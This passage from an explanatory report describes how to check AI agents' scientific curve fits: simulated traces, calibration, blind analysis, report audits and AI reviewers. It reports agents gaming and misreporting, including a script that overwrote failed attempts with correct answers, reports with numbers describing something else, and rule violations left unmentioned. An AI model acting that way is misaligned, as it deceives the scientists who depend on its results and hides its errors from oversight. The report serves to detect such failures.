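The other count, how often one exponential is chosen, needs a separate standard. If the usual chi-squared rule held, AICc would wrongly choose two exponentials in about 22 of the 200 traces and BIC in about two. The rule doesn't hold exactly for a second exponential, which is a good reason to simulate. When the truth is two emitters with rates of 0.18 and 0.22, one exponential should be chosen nearly every time even if the code is correct, because this many photons can't separate those rates. With rates of 0.1 and 0.4, two exponentials should nearly always be chosen, and failure to do so would suggest a problem with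 the optimiser or the scoring.

The fourth row shows the test's main weakness, which is that it misses errors shared by the simulation and the fit. If the agent's forward model contains exp(−t/γ) and the scientist uses the same function to simulate the traces, the simulated light fades at 5 per nanosecond while the file lists the true rate as 0.2. The fit reverses the error and returns 0.2, so all the counts look perfect, but on real data with a rate of 0.2 the code would return 5. A detector response missing from both programs would also go undetected. The simulation therefore needs its own code, written from the source equations and the instrument's specification. Penkov and colleagues' simulations could expose a wrong X-ray wavelength only because the simulated beam and the fit used different wavelengths.

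The procedure also leaves the agent's decisions untested, because it reruns only the frozen code. If the agent looked at the residuals before deciding which bins to drop, the frozen code repeats that decision on each trace without checking the new residuals. Testing the decision requires running the agent from the start on each trace. At $30 a run, the cost of Kleidermacher and colleagues' cheapest analysis, 200 runs would cost $6,000. Twenty runs would cost $600 and could still reveal an agent that often reports a second emitter where none exists.

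### Simulation-based calibration

The 200 traces all had the same true γ, and an error bar that is right at that value can be wrong at others. Simulation-based calibration therefore varies the true γ. For each trace, the analyst draws a true γ from the prior, simulates the data, computes the posterior, draws 99 values of γ from it and counts how many lie below the true one. If the posteriors are correct, the count is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 99, so with 200 traces each tenth of the range should hold about 20 counts, give or take 4.

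The shape of any departure from that flat pattern shows how the posteriors are wrong. Too many results at both ends mean that the posteriors are too narrow, too many in the middle mean that they are too wide, and a tilt towards one end means that they are biased. Code that ignored the data and returned the prior every time would still pass, because the truth and the 99 draws would all come from the same distribution. Checking that the posterior is narrower than the prior catches this failure.

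Calibration can take a lot of computation. Kuhn and colleagues explain that Markov chain Monte Carlo, the standard way to sample a posterior, needs so many simulations that it is often impractical for physics-based battery models. Calibration would multiply that number by 200. They recommend faster approximate methods, which suit calibration well because each posterior takes less computation and the test shows whether the approximation has distorted the error bars.

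### Choice of model

Before the agent sees the data, the scientist should write down the candidate models, the data cuts, the score and the acceptance threshold, and store them where the agent can't edit them. Anyone can then check whether the rules were changed to suit the result. This doesn't protect against a list that lacks the right model. If the agent later proposes a new candidate, the scientist can admit it but should label it as an addition and test it on fresh data.

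A chi-squared threshold set for one sample may not work for another, as the mirror fits showed, so it is better to set the threshold from the simulated traces. The analyst fits the correct model to all 200 traces and uses the tenth-highest chi-squared value as the threshold, which is about 121 for the decay curve. A correct model will then fail about 5% of the time.

The software around the agent should also log every fit, with its model, number of data points, seed and score. A reader needs the total number of fits to apply the stricter standards of evidence described earlier. The log won't show which choices depended on the data.

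When a result suggests an unplanned check, applying that check to all the results keeps an analyst from using it only against the unwelcome ones. In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, Frochte and Schmidt fixed the task texts and the residual threshold before grading any run. They added the power balance check later, because one delivered model looked suspicious, and applied it to every model with a motor.

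Blind analysis hides the answer until the method is final. For the decay curve, a colleague could multiply all the times by a secret factor, say 1.13. A true rate of 0.200 then comes out as 0.177, while the residuals and chi-squared stay the same. The agent can choose the cuts, background and optimiser without knowing whether the rate agrees with a published value, and the colleague removes the factor at the end. The colleague must apply any cut given in picoseconds before scaling the times, and the agent must not have access to the original file.

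The secret factor hides only the rate. To hide the number of emitters too, the colleague can mix the real trace with nine simulated ones, some with one emitter and some with two, and have the agent analyse all ten. Gravitational-wave physicists ran a similar test in September 2010, when a small team secretly added an artificial signal to the data from the LIGO and Virgo detectors. Their colleagues found it, analysed it and drafted a paper before learning in March 2011 that it wasn't real. Blinding prevents an analyst from steering towards an expected answer, but it doesn't prevent honest coding errors.

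### Report

A reviewer can check the agent's report by copying the delivered files to an empty folder, running them and comparing every number in the report with the output. This catches results that the agent typed in rather than computed, files that still hold the starting values, and scripts that depend on something the agent didn't deliver. In the Modelica study, such checks took only a few simulations per model.

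The checker has to confirm which model, dataset and quantity each number belongs to, because most of the unsupported numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced did appear in the agents' files but described something else. Someone should also read the model file itself. Frochte and Schmidt found several models that matched the data but broke the rule about permitted components, and none of the accompanying reports noted the violations.

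Recomputing a result can't show whether the outputs were interpreted correctly. In the study of 936 agents discussed next, audits reproduced every headline finding they tested by recomputing it from saved files. Yet some agents there had plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded server as a "collapse" in performance.

### Can AI reviewers find the errors?

*A Society of AI Scientists*, by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, is the largest study of agents checking one another (summarised in Maier 2026, *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*). For twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote studies, mostly about small language models, and reviewed each other's work. One laboratory founded a journal, whose agents wrote 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each.

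Referees that read only the text could barely tell sound work from flawed work. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions disclosed the limitation. If half of all drafts are flawed, an objection from such a referee raises the probability of a flaw from 50% to only 52%.

Reading the code worked better. During a pause in refereeing, the agent that edited the journal read the code of three waiting submissions and within 15 minutes found that the code in each differed from the paper. One script had overwritten failed attempts with the correct answer. Another agent turned 276 referee criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. These tests overturned the main conclusion for 77 of the 156 major criticisms and 24 of the 120 minor ones. Scientists should therefore take a major objection from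 an AI referee seriously, but test it before acting on it.

Agents were worse at judging what results mean. Of 552 abstracts with null results, 68% presented the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was none. Kleidermacher and colleagues' agent made a similar mistake about spectral diffusion. Maier reports that agents from the same model families shared blind spots, and about two-thirds of the 936 agents ran on Claude models. It therefore seems sensible to use a reviewer from another model family.

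AI reviewers can also report errors that aren't there. In November 2026, Casey Handmer published an audit that used Claude Opus 5.5 to list 872 major errors in astrophysics papers. The audit screened about 50,000 papers, but only for problems such as plagiarism and retractions; the 872 entries came from 659 papers that it examined in detail, or about 1.3 per paper. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) argues that many of the listed errors were the AI's own mistakes.

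Durrett, a computer scientist, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to look at a few entries about papers he knew. The first concerned simulations of how the amount of heavy elements in galaxies changes over time. According to the audit, the simulations agreed with observations only because the paper mixed different calibrations, methods for converting a galaxy's spectrum into an amount of heavy elements. Torrey replied that calling the agreement a "match" was perhaps generous but that the evidence supported it, so this was not an error. He added that the audit's proposed correction was barely readable and relied on a single calibration, which astronomers generally avoid because each one is uncertain. Torrey had co-authored one of the papers that the audit cited against the claim, so he had no obvious reason to defend it.

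A few entries aren't enough to estimate what share of the 872 are wrong, but they suggest which kinds of entry to distrust. An entry about whether a simulation "matches" an observation depends on judgement. Another entry alleges that a method for simulating supernovae doesn't conserve momentum exactly, although its paper claims it does, and a short script that adds up the momentum could check this.

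AI reviewers have done better where mistakes are objective. Human experts confirmed 263 (83%) of the 316 possible mistakes flagged by the checker in *To Err Is Human*. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen mathematics papers. The AI flagged a mistake in five papers, including one of Castillo-Ramirez's own, and all five mistakes were real. Neither result shows how many mistakes the AI missed.

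Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, measured how often AI reviewers miss errors, using economics papers with known errors. The best reviewers found about 30% of the errors eighteen months earlier, five in six by February 2026, and 99% in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol became available in Codex. The 99% figure is for papers with a single error. Reviewers did worse when a paper contained several, as a flawed fit often does. Their confidence scores were also too unreliable for deciding when a person could skip the review. Results can also depend heavily on the choice of reviewer. Torres (2026), in *No. 032*, mentions a study in which recommendations on the same papers varied sixfold between language models.

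### Where should a person step in?

Human reviewers miss errors too, though nobody seems to have measured how many they miss in an agent's curve fits. The nearest evidence comes from NeurIPS 2025 papers, where about five mistakes per paper got past the human authors and referees if 83% of the flagged mistakes are real. According to a Russian news report by Гоменюк (2026), *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, language models are also better than people at finding methodological errors in clinical studies, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 99%.

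Checking an agent's work still requires expertise. In an account published by Anthropic, a physicist describes supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in theoretical physics. The work took two weeks instead of the usual year, but Claude was sloppy enough that the physicist found specialist knowledge essential for judging its accuracy. The work also went through 110 drafts, about eight a day, which is more than anyone could check line by line, so a reviewer has to choose which parts to check.

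The best time to pause the agent for review is after it writes its plan, because most of the variation between Kleidermacher and colleagues' runs arose there and a mistake in the plan will carry into every later analysis. A plan is short, and correcting it takes no computing time. The reviewer should check the candidate models, the data cuts, the values taken from the literature and the acceptance threshold. In the diamond experiment, a reviewer who compared the data cut with the detector's response time could have noticed that some of the detector's signal might remain after the cut.

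The second stop comes after the agent writes its code library and before it uses the experimental data. The reviewer needs to read only the forward model and the likelihood, which may be a few dozen lines, and look at the results of the simulated traces. Watching the agent run its scripts is a poorer use of the reviewer's time, because automatic gates can do much of that work.

The reviewer should check the agent's report last, starting with the table of fitted values. Several warning signs appear in the table but not in the summary: a length unchanged from its starting value, an uncertainty larger than the value itself, and a lifetime shorter than the detector can resolve. The reviewer should then check the wording. If the agent rules out an effect, the reviewer should find the fit that included the effect and check that this fit converged, used enough emitters or layers, and would have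 detected the effect in simulated data containing it.
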